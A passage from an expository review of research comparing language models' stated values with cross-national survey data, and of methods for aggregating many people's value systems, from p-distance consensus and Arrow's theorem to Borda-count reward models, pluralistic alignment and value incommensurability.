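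Model A matches the country's mean exactly and agrees with nobody in it. Model B misses the mean but reproduces the disagreement. The last column comes from a formula that treats both sets of answers as bell curves:

distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Real answers are often not bell-shaped, but the formula still accounts for a missing spread, unlike a comparison of means. Matching the means is enough to predict a country's average answer, but estimating how many people would object to a new divorce law also requires the spread.

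Measures of average agreement can also give a model a higher score for choosing middle answers. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 is an average of 1.2 points away from people's answers, while one that always answers 1 is an average of 2 points away. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest agreement scores, at 0.745 and 0.708, and both tended to choose the midpoint. GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. Because choosing the midpoint can raise a score, these results don't show that Claude Opus 4.7 shares more of Europeans' values than GPT-5.5 does.

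### Whose answers the models resemble

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They asked each model 242 survey questions, each set against 625 backgrounds that varied factors such as economic pressure and social rank. They then converted the human and model answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and applied the distance formula, extended to ten dimensions.

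Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from differences in the means rather than the spread. The average distance between people was 0.53, while GPT-5 was 0.97 from the worldwide human mean, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those of any national population. This comparison is loose because a country's variation comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from changes in the background it was given.

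The scores depend on which values each survey question is supposed to reflect. Zhang and colleagues had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) label the questions and settled the labels by majority vote. For the question "how important are friends in your life", all five chose stimulation and conformity. Schwartz's theory classes concern for people close to oneself as benevolence, and it places stimulation and conformity in opposing groups. Rating friends as important therefore raises the scores for two conflicting values equally. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake.

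Another reason for doubt is that power ranks second among the ten values in this study's worldwide human results, whereas people who answer Schwartz's own questionnaire usually put it near the bottom. People and models are scored the same way, so a large distance between them still means that their answers differ. But we should be wary of claims about which values the models hold, such as the finding that most leading models resemble a small group of people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

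The European study avoids the labelling problem by comparing answers directly. It also covers differences within countries, which most such studies leave out. Averaged over the ten models, agreement was 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians. It was 0.04 higher for people who live comfortably on their income than for people who find it very difficult to live on theirs. Agreement for Muslims was 0.035 below that of the average respondent, the lowest of any social group. More educated and less religious people generally agreed more with the models.

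Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differ only because of the social makeup of their populations, for example because Sweden has more graduates. They reweighted each country's respondents to give every country roughly the same mix of 15 social characteristics, including age, income, education and religion. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029.

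They also calculated how much of the variation in individual agreement each factor could predict. Country alone accounted for between 7 per cent (Mistral Large) and 28 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6), at least as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined accounted for between 28 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 43 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7).

The pattern changed when they used only the 21 Schwartz items. Country mattered much less than the social characteristics for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, but still mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6. The other questions cover political and social opinions, which may follow a country's politics and media more closely than abstract values do. Researchers can therefore make national culture look more or less important by choosing different questions.

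Refusals also affect the results. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 21 per cent of the time. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, and models and people may differ most on them.

### Answering as another population

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested whether models imitate some populations better than others. They had nine open models from 2023 and 2024 answer 160 World Values Survey questions as members of 2,420 groups in 59 countries, such as women aged 18 to 24 in a given country. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. This measure accounts for spread but ignores the order of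 the options. If everyone in a country answers "very important", a model that always answers "rather important" scores zero, the same as one that always answers "not at all important".

GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model, with an average score of 0.739. Most models were better at imitating richer countries and countries with more Internet use. GLM-4-9B's average scores differed only modestly between countries, with a standard deviation of about 0.036, but it failed badly on some questions. Over 95 per cent of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans, but GLM-4-9B predicted around 40 per cent for both. On more than half of the questions, its "Iraqi" answers were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis' answers.

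Some of the inequality may come from how much people in each country agree. A model that spreads its answers too widely will be furthest off where nearly everyone gives the same answer, as Iraqis do about family. The model would still be failing to imitate people's answers, but that would not necessarily mean it favours American values.

These models are old, but Abels and colleagues found similar problems in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Naming a country in the prompt moved Gemma 4 31B's position on the cultural map towards that country, but not far enough. The usual prompting methods also worked better for the United Kingdom than for countries such as Ghana.

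### How much the wording matters

The most serious objection is that a model's survey answers may reflect the prompt as much as the model itself. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions. They listed the answer options in ascending or descending order and had the models reply with either a number or the words of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing the options could therefore change which country's answers a model's appear to match.

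Answers to indirect questions were no more stable. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite sides of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the models judged 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, on a scale from −1 to 1, but almost none on attitudes to hierarchy. This is weaker evidence of randomness than the reversed lists, because reasoning can legitimately change an answer, as it may when a person has to justify a hiring decision.

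Forcing a model to choose can create a ranking where it would otherwise express none. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries using a scale with a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared again.

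The ranking could still be meaningful despite the neutral answers, because a model may have learned to say that all lives are equal and still favour some people when it has to choose. The version with a neutral option is the fairer test for a chatbot that answers questions about ethics. The forced choices may be more relevant for software that must decide whom to help first, provided they stay the same when the wording and order change.

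Khan and colleagues also grouped countries using only some of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, a standard set in cross-cultural research, and compared the result with groups based on all six. With only one or two dimensions, the two groupings matched little better than chance, both in human data and in models' imitations of the countries. A model that is close to Japan on the two-dimensional Inglehart-Welzel map may therefore be far from Japan in other ways.

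Khan and colleagues' results show that the way a question is asked can change a model's answers enough to spoil a comparison between countries. They don't show that models are more sensitive to wording than people are. Several of the variations came from research on how question design affects human answers, and Khan and colleagues didn't give people the same variants. They recommend that researchers register their tests in advance and invite others to look for question formats that overturn the results. A designer can at least ask every question in both orders, with and without a neutral option, and ignore any difference between countries that is smaller than the difference between formats.

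Repeating the same prompt does not replace these checks, because a model can give the same answer every time and still change it when someone reverses the options. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 per cent of questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so on 15 per cent.

### More information and calibrated personas

When a model lacks information about a population, researchers can add it to the prompt. Jian and colleagues added the group's real answers to three related questions. When they found those questions by keyword search, the best-known method, the variation in GLM-4-9B's accuracy between countries fell from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent of its average accuracy. Prompting in the local language can also help. Qwen2.5-72B was asked to choose between freedom and security as a Jordanian. In English, it put all its probability on freedom, although 90 per cent of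 Jordanians choose security. In Arabic, it put 79 per cent on security. But local-language prompts reduced accuracy for some combinations of model and country.

Abels and colleagues instead use personas, descriptions of people for the model to imitate. They take real respondents from the target country and turn each one's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into sentences. The model then answers other survey questions as each person, and they average the results. In tests on ten countries, for most combinations of model and country, this was more accurate than naming the country or describing people's age, sex and education. Accuracy improved most for countries that models usually imitate badly, such as Ghana. Adding a persona's nationality made little difference, which suggests that the stated values already carried much of that information.

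The imitated populations were still too uniform. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, but this can also shift the mean. Abels and colleagues correct for the shift with

new probability of option *k* ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × e^(β*r*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the original probability, *r*ₖ is the option's position on the scale and *T* is the temperature. They choose β to restore the original mean. Here is an invented example with *T* = 2:

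| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 3.95 |
| Flattened | 6.5% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 61.3% | 12.9% | 3.68 |
| Flattened and corrected | 2.5% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 65.0% | 19.2% | 3.95 |

To test the method fairly, they set the temperature for each question using only the other questions. The calibrated answers came much closer to the diversity of human answers. By design, calibration leaves the predicted means unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong mean. It would not have changed the Jordanian answer in English, because a distribution with all its probability on one option is the same at any temperature.

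Personas also require survey data from the population they represent. They can help extend an existing survey to new questions, but they can't substitute for a survey in a country that has none. They improve a model's imitations but don't change the values it expresses without a persona.

### Training a model on survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) change the model itself. Their data come from the joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. Their released dataset covers a sample of 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries.

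They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern what people ought to do. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model then wrote several everyday scenarios, each with one reply that fits the respondent's answers and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 examples.

Agarwal and colleagues used the examples to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, for each of five countries. Their method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other one. They tested the trained models on 900 dilemmas based on a different survey, GLOBE, which measured nine cultural dimensions among middle managers in 62 societies. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies. The average error was lower than the original model's in every country, by between 16 per cent (Japan) and 28 per cent (India).

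People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's reply over the original model's 66 per cent of the time, though the result for Brazil alone, 58 per cent, was not statistically significant. The raters saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the advantage in ordinary use is probably smaller. They preferred the trained model's reply to that of a model trained on another international dataset, Community Alignment, 57 per cent of the time, which was not significant either.

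The five trained models were also much more alike than the five countries, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Training the models instead to imitate the preferred replies raised this to 30 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a shift, shared by all five models, away from the original model's defaults. It would be useful to test whether the Indian model fits India better than the Japanese model does.

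Shifting a model's values may not always require retraining. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the least resource-intensive way to shift each of Schwartz's ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases on new data. A prompt alone was enough in 17 of the 20, so always predicting "a prompt" would have been right more often.

### Steering reward models with a value profile

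Developers could also adapt the reward model that scores a chatbot's replies during training. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model can pick the reply that suits a particular user. Each user profile combined about 200 statements based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey with four preferences about style, such as long or short replies. The study tested two purpose-built reward models and four general language models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B).

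With the full profile, even the best judge chose correctly less than 75 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only examples that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under the same condition. Still, the gap suggests that the judges often fail to find or use the one relevant statement among 200. A designer may get better results by selecting the relevant values than by supplying everything known about the user.

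When a user's values favoured one reply and their style preferences favoured the other, the judges followed style more often, by an average of about 33 percentage points. The bias remained when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style. A chatbot trained with such a judge might give a short secular answer to a religious user who likes short answers.

### Stated values and behaviour

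A good match with a survey shows that a model, under a particular prompt, answers the survey's questions much as a population does, but not that it will act on the same values when it screens job applicants or drafts a will. People also often act against the values they state, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites research on this gap going back to 1934.

Even establishing a model's stated values can be hard. Li describes a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues in which language models' answers had a coherent structure, consistent with theories of human values, only when the prompt gave them a person to imitate. Otherwise, their values seemed to depend on the prompt.

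There is less direct evidence about behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues used dilemmas because a model's answers to direct questions can differ from its actions, but a reply to an imaginary dilemma is still only text. The cover letters that Khan and colleagues used are closer to a real task, but their experiment tested whether the models' choices were stable, not whether they matched the models' stated values.

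The reward-model study offers a partial check, because a reward model's task is to choose between replies. When given no user profile, all six judges favoured replies that treat God as unimportant. This fits the European finding that models' survey answers are closer to those of less religious people, although the two studies tested different models. The judges disagreed with one another on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

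A direct test would compare a model's answers about values with the same model's work. Researchers could ask it how important tradition, achievement and the other values are, using several wordings, and then give it ordinary tasks that put those values in conflict without naming them, such as ranking job applicants, planning a family event or editing a speech. If its work implies a different ranking of the values from its answers, a developer should rely on the work.

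## Combining the value systems of many people

A chatbot can apply Jordanian values when answering one user and Swedish values when answering the next, but a city can adopt only one traffic plan. If the planners use software that takes values into account, they have to combine the residents' value systems into one or find another way to handle their disagreements.

### Why ranking values is not like voting

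The simplest approach is to ask residents to rank the values and count the rankings like votes. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, explain how this can go wrong. Two people may both rank security first, although one wants more citizens to own guns for protection and the other wants strict gun control. A vote would make security the group's most important value. But if a program then averaged their scores for how well gun ownership serves security, +1 and −1 would give 0, so security would give no guidance about guns.

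Abia and colleagues discuss several remedies for cases where people interpret the same value differently. Designers can split "security" into "public security" and "private security", so that the disagreement appears in the weights. They can leave a value out of the consensus when interpretations of it differ too much. They can also impose one definition on everybody, which makes the rankings comparable but ignores what some people meant.

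Combining weights and groundings separately causes trouble even when nobody's definition is strange. Suppose a city wants to install street cameras. One resident thinks the cameras will deter burglars but intrude on everyone's freedom. Another thinks people will feel freer to go out at night but fears that criminals will steal the footage.

| | Weights (security, freedom) | Scores for cameras (security, freedom) | Total |
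|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 0.9, 0.1 | +0.5, −1 | +0.35 |
| Second resident | 0.1, 0.9 | −1, +0.5 | +0.35 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both residents support the cameras, and the averaged value system rejects them. An ordinary vote on the cameras would have been unanimous.

Abia and colleagues propose a principle they call minimal decision divergence, which would avoid this result. Designers would look for the value system whose decisions differ as little as possible from those that people's own value systems support. They present the principle as a direction for research and expect the calculation to become difficult when there are many possible decisions.

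### Minimising the distance to everyone

Lera-Leri and colleagues, whose judgement functions score how far an action promotes a value, look for the value system closest to everybody's. For a single number, suppose person *i* gives the answer *x*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ. The consensus *c* is the number that minimises

(Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *c*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

The designer chooses *p*, which can be any number from 1 upwards. The larger it is, the more the biggest disagreements count. With equal weights, three cases have simple solutions:

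- *p* = 1 gives the median. Moving *c* up a little brings it closer to everyone above it and further from everyone below it, so the total distance falls as long as more people are above.
- *p* = 2 gives the mean, because the sum of squared distances is smallest where the differences above and below cancel out.
- *p* = ∞ gives the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers, because only the largest distance counts.

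If five people answer 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the results are as follows.

| *p* | Consensus | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, after the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The second label is misleading because the person furthest from the consensus need not be badly off. A millionaire with unusual opinions shifts the midpoint as much as a member of a persecuted minority would. Abia and colleagues suggest a high *p* for cases such as wheelchair ramps, which matter a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, but this helps only if those few people's answers are also the extreme ones.

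The choice of *p* also affects how easily people can manipulate the result. If the person who answered 0.9 says 1.0 instead, the median stays at 0.30, the mean rises to 0.44 and the midpoint rises to 0.60.

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine whole value systems by applying the formula twice, once to the groundings and once to the preferences between values. With *p* = 2, this is the averaging that went wrong with the street cameras.

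### Religiosity against permissiveness in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the formula to the 34 national value systems described earlier. In these systems, the share of respondents who call religion important represents a country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness, and a share above 0.5 means that religiosity ranks first. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds the results for *p* = 2 and *p* = 3.

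| Consensus preference for religiosity | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 3 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Countries count by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

When every country counts equally, religiosity ranks first at every *p* tested. When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first at *p* = 1 and *p* = 2, largely because Germany, France and Britain have large populations and lean towards it, but religiosity ranks first again at *p* = 3. A designer could therefore obtain either ranking from the same survey answers through the choice of weights and *p*.

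The figure of 0.504 is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems. Seventeen countries are below 0.5 and seventeen above, and the two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Every number between those two gives the same total distance, so a consensus of 0.49, which ranks permissiveness first, would have been equally good.

The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22). These countries have about 2 per cent of the total population, and the other 32 could give any answers between theirs without affecting the result. Population makes no difference because the weights drop out of the formula as *p* grows. In this case, when all countries count equally, moving from 0.504 to 0.580 raises the average distance only from 0.181 to 0.186 and cuts the largest from 0.436 to 0.360.

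When Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 795 residents from the Dutch energy survey, the extreme settings of *p* lost more information. At *p* = ∞, all five values tied for third place, so the consensus ranking contained no information. At *p* = 1, the ranking was usable, but the consensus linked no value to any policy option because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the residents. This left out the link between leadership and having the municipality take charge, which 45 per cent of residents had made. The mean preserved both the ranking and the links.

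Lera-Leri and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration, so it should not count as a finding about Europe. As noted earlier, the share of a population that holds a preference does not measure how strongly anyone holds it. The survey question also doesn't show how anyone ranks religiosity against another value. Respondents rated only the importance of religion, on a four-point scale, and everyone who chose one of the bottom two answers counted as preferring permissiveness, including people with strict secular views. In Azerbaijan, these supposedly permissive respondents were slightly more hostile to same-sex parents than the religious ones were, scoring −0.85 compared with −0.83. Measuring the preference would require asking people about cases where the two values conflict.

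### Several agreements

Georgia and Czechia may have no useful consensus. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let a population settle into several groups, each with its own agreed value system. Each person has a limit on how far an agreement may depart from their own weights and groundings. The program links people whose value systems are within each other's limits, then repeatedly moves each person's position towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling it back towards their original view. It drops a link when two positions are too far apart and adds one when they come close enough. People who remain connected end up with the same value system.

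The pull towards someone's original view is stronger for values that matter more to them. If a person's rating is *x* and their weight for that value is *w*, an agreed rating of *y* costs them

((*y* − *x*) / (1 − *w*))²

The first two of the four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing rated the car 7 and 3 for safety, and gave safety weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The plain average of their ratings is 5. If only these two had to agree, the lowest total cost would be at 3.8, which is much closer to the rating of the friend who cares more about safety.

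Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested three limits on how far a country would concede, using data on 36 countries from the European Values Study. The strictest limit produced eleven groups, a looser one produced two, and the loosest produced a single agreement. The researchers set the limits at the first, second and third quartiles of the distances between value systems, without asking the countries. The number of groups therefore depends on the chosen limit and is not a finding about Europe.

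When the countries are split into two groups, the more religious group contains most of Eastern Europe along with Italy and Portugal, and the other is mainly Western European. According to the paper's text, the religious group rated divorce and same-sex parenting higher than the permissive group did. This appears to be a labelling error, because in the 2022 table for 34 countries, religious respondents' average score for same-sex parenting is −0.51 in the countries that lean towards religiosity and +0.06 in the rest. The scores for divorce differ in the same direction.

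Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were closer to these agreements than to a single consensus. Some of that improvement is automatic, because smaller groups can always fit their members more closely. In the energy survey, the strictest limit split 876 residents into 45 groups, many of which contained one person. A looser limit gave eight groups, and becoming a major energy supplier ranked first in one of them and last in another. The council could use such groups to offer different policies in different districts if the groups live in different places. For a decision covering the whole municipality, it would still have to combine the eight agreements.

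### Asking people how to combine their values

Designers chose *p* in all these examples. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose a method called HCVA that takes *p* from the people whose values the program combines.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri's test used the 2016 European Social Survey, with tradition and hedonism as the values and an EU-wide social benefit scheme as the action to judge. Respondents also said whether a fair society should have small differences in living standards. They counted agreement as support for the egalitarian end of the scale, *p* = ∞, and disagreement as support for the utilitarian end, *p* = 1. The match is loose, because someone can want a more equal distribution of income without wanting extreme opinions to have more influence.

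Combining these answers requires a value of *p*, but *p* is also what the method is meant to find. Trevorrow and Ajmeri avoid this circularity by combining the answers many times, starting at *p* = 1 and raising it in steps of 0.1 until the result hardly changes. They then average the results and select the *p* whose result is closest to that average, in this case *p* = 2.5.

As they describe it, this rule would, oddly, select the same *p* even if every egalitarian became a utilitarian and every utilitarian an egalitarian. Each result would change from *c* to 1 − *c*, and the average would change in the same way, so the same *p* would still be closest. The selected *p* therefore depends on how people's opinions are distributed, not on which principle they favour.

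Each of the 23 countries then voted for the consensus closest to its own value system. HCVA received ten votes. Seven went to the transition point, which is the *p* (here 2.2) at which the consensus is equally far from those at the two ends of the scale. Three other methods shared the remaining six. But HCVA and the transition point produced nearly identical value systems. Rounded to two decimals, they differed by 0.01 in the preference for tradition over hedonism and not at all in how they scored the benefit scheme. When Trevorrow and Ajmeri replaced the real opinions about fairness with eight artificial sets, the transition point won on seven of them.

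Asking people about the rule is still a good idea, because the choice of *p* can decide the outcome. Answers to a direct question would be better evidence than opinions about living standards. Designers could show people the results under several rules, using invented data so that nobody knows which rule favours their own side, and ask which result is fairest.

### Arrow's theorem

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with the choice of *p*. Suppose three people rank three values:

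- The first ranks security above freedom and freedom above tradition.
- The second ranks freedom above tradition and tradition above security.
- The third ranks tradition above security and security above freedom.

Security beats freedom, freedom beats tradition, and tradition beats security, each by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

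The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any set of complete and transitive rankings, and always returns a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone ranks *a* above *b*, so does the result.
- The result's order of *a* and *b* depends only on how people order *a* and *b*, and not on where they place other options.
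- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule for combining preferences uses only rankings. As Abia and colleagues note, the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to cardinal preferences, which also record how much better one option is than another. Cardinal information alone does not remove the impossibility. If each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, doubling one person's scores leaves that person's preferences unchanged but can change which option has the highest total. Adding scores makes sense only if a unit means the same for everyone. Helping the worst-off person instead requires a way to compare people's levels of wellbeing.

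The *p*-distance method makes this kind of assumption when it treats a grade of 0.75 as meaning the same thing whoever gives it. It can still produce circles. If the three rankings above are written as grades of 0 and 1, the median is 1 for security over freedom, freedom over tradition, and tradition over security. The mean is 0.67 in all three cases, which gives the same circle with weaker preferences. At *p* = ∞ every grade is 0.5 and the values tie. This problem could not arise in the European case because it had only two values.

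Unanimity is the least controversial of Arrow's conditions. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) use a version of it to test AI agents because, they argue, the impossibility results do not undermine it. An agent fails if it picks one option when everyone involved prefers another that the relevant authorities permit. The averaged value system that rejected the street cameras would fail this test.

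### What a reward model learns from a mixed group

In the energy survey, Lera-Leri and colleagues combined positions in a ranking instead of pairwise grades. Averaging positions always gives a transitive order, and it is the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. The Borda count pays for this by breaking Arrow's third condition. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, while 40 per cent rank *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. The average points are

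*a*: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

*b*: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

*c*: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

So *b* wins, although most people prefer *a*. If *c* were not on the list, *a* would win by 60 to 40.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count when developers use the Bradley-Terry equation to fit it to the choices of a mixed group, without data on who made each choice. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

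Without the small penalty that keeps scores finite, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted share of wins equal to its observed share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the order of the scores must match the order of the observed shares, which is the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the penalty leaves this order unchanged.

A developer who adds some poor answers like *c* to the comparisons can therefore change which of the good answers scores highest. People can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who favour *a* pretend to like *b* least, *b* falls to 0.8 points, *c* rises to 1.0, and *a* wins with 1.2.

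The Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users value information about the grant at 4 and other content at 5, while the remaining 20 per cent value them at 10 and 2. Information about the grant has the higher average value, 5.2 against 4.4, but the other content wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out.

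More comparisons would not correct this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from anonymous choices between pairs. If the poorer students valued the grant at 3 instead of 10, the other content would have the higher average, yet every choice would stay the same. Numerical ratings can recover the averages only if people use the scale in the same way, which is doubtful, as the earlier example of Ana and Ben showed. The average is also not always the better guide, since people with extreme preferences can greatly influence it.

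A reward model can at least indicate where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied to each comparison. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that used the low end of each answer's range did so 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Using the low end resembles choosing a high *p*, because strong objections from a minority count for more.

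### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A chatbot often doesn't need a consensus, because it can discuss a disagreement without settling it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to do this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

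- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable view. The model would explain the cases for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and no change. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
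- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a population do. If 50 per cent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, so should the model's answers over many runs.

Overton pluralism suits a user who wants to understand a controversy, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that decision can exclude a minority as completely as taking the median does. Few studies have tested it with the people concerned. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real population to compare with, and four of these were on Overton pluralism. All four treated the population as a whole, and none checked whether a particular country or social group found its own views in the answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers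 can train a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier method needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results, but less so for giving advice. A resident who asks once gets one answer, and one time in five that answer will be the case for no change, with no sign that most residents disagree. A model can also match the whole population well while making large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second choose option A. A model that reverses these figures correctly predicts 50 per cent overall but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

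Steerable pluralism avoids combining anyone's values, because each user or community can set its own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as one form of it. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because a model that predicts one user's preferences well may still represent the wider population badly. Steerable pluralism also requires a model to apply the chosen values consistently. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models as agents in three moral dilemmas, and none behaved coherently across all three. In one case, rewording the situation without altering any relevant fact changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. A community that sets such a model's values cannot be sure what the model will decide.

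A city council deciding whether to close a street to cars could use an Overton-pluralistic model to collect the arguments, a distributional one to estimate how many residents would object, and a steerable one to examine the plan from the viewpoint of people who cannot walk far. None of the three would settle the question, so the council would still have to choose, and its choice would bind the residents who disagreed.

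## The argument that some options cannot be ranked

Every method for combining people's value systems starts from rankings or scores that each person is assumed to have. Some philosophers argue that even a single person who knows all the facts will sometimes be unable to rank two options, because neither is better and they are not equally good. If these philosophers are right, asking people better questions will not always produce a ranking.

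### From conflicting values to incomparable options

*Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces the modern debate to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin argued that people's ultimate aims conflict and share no common measure. He thought that grading them all on one scale would treat a moral decision as something a slide rule could work out.

That claim can mean several things. The philosopher Bernard Williams listed four, ranging from the modest claim that no single unit measures every value to the drastic claim that no conflict between values can be resolved rationally. Someone can accept the first without accepting the last. Two options can be easy to rank without a common unit, even when neither is better on every value. Almost anyone would break a lunch date to pull a child out of a river, even though keeping the date would show more loyalty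 to the friend. Conversely, options may be impossible to rank even if there is only one basic value. John Stuart Mill described pleasure as varying in quality as well as amount, and two pleasures might differ too much in quality to compare.

Joseph Raz moved the question from values to options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career should make it better than the musical one, but the improved legal career would not seem better either. Raz held that good reasons support each career but do not determine which to choose. On this view, either choice is reasonable, and the person decides by an act of will.

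Raz also argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz held that believing companionship and money incomparable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

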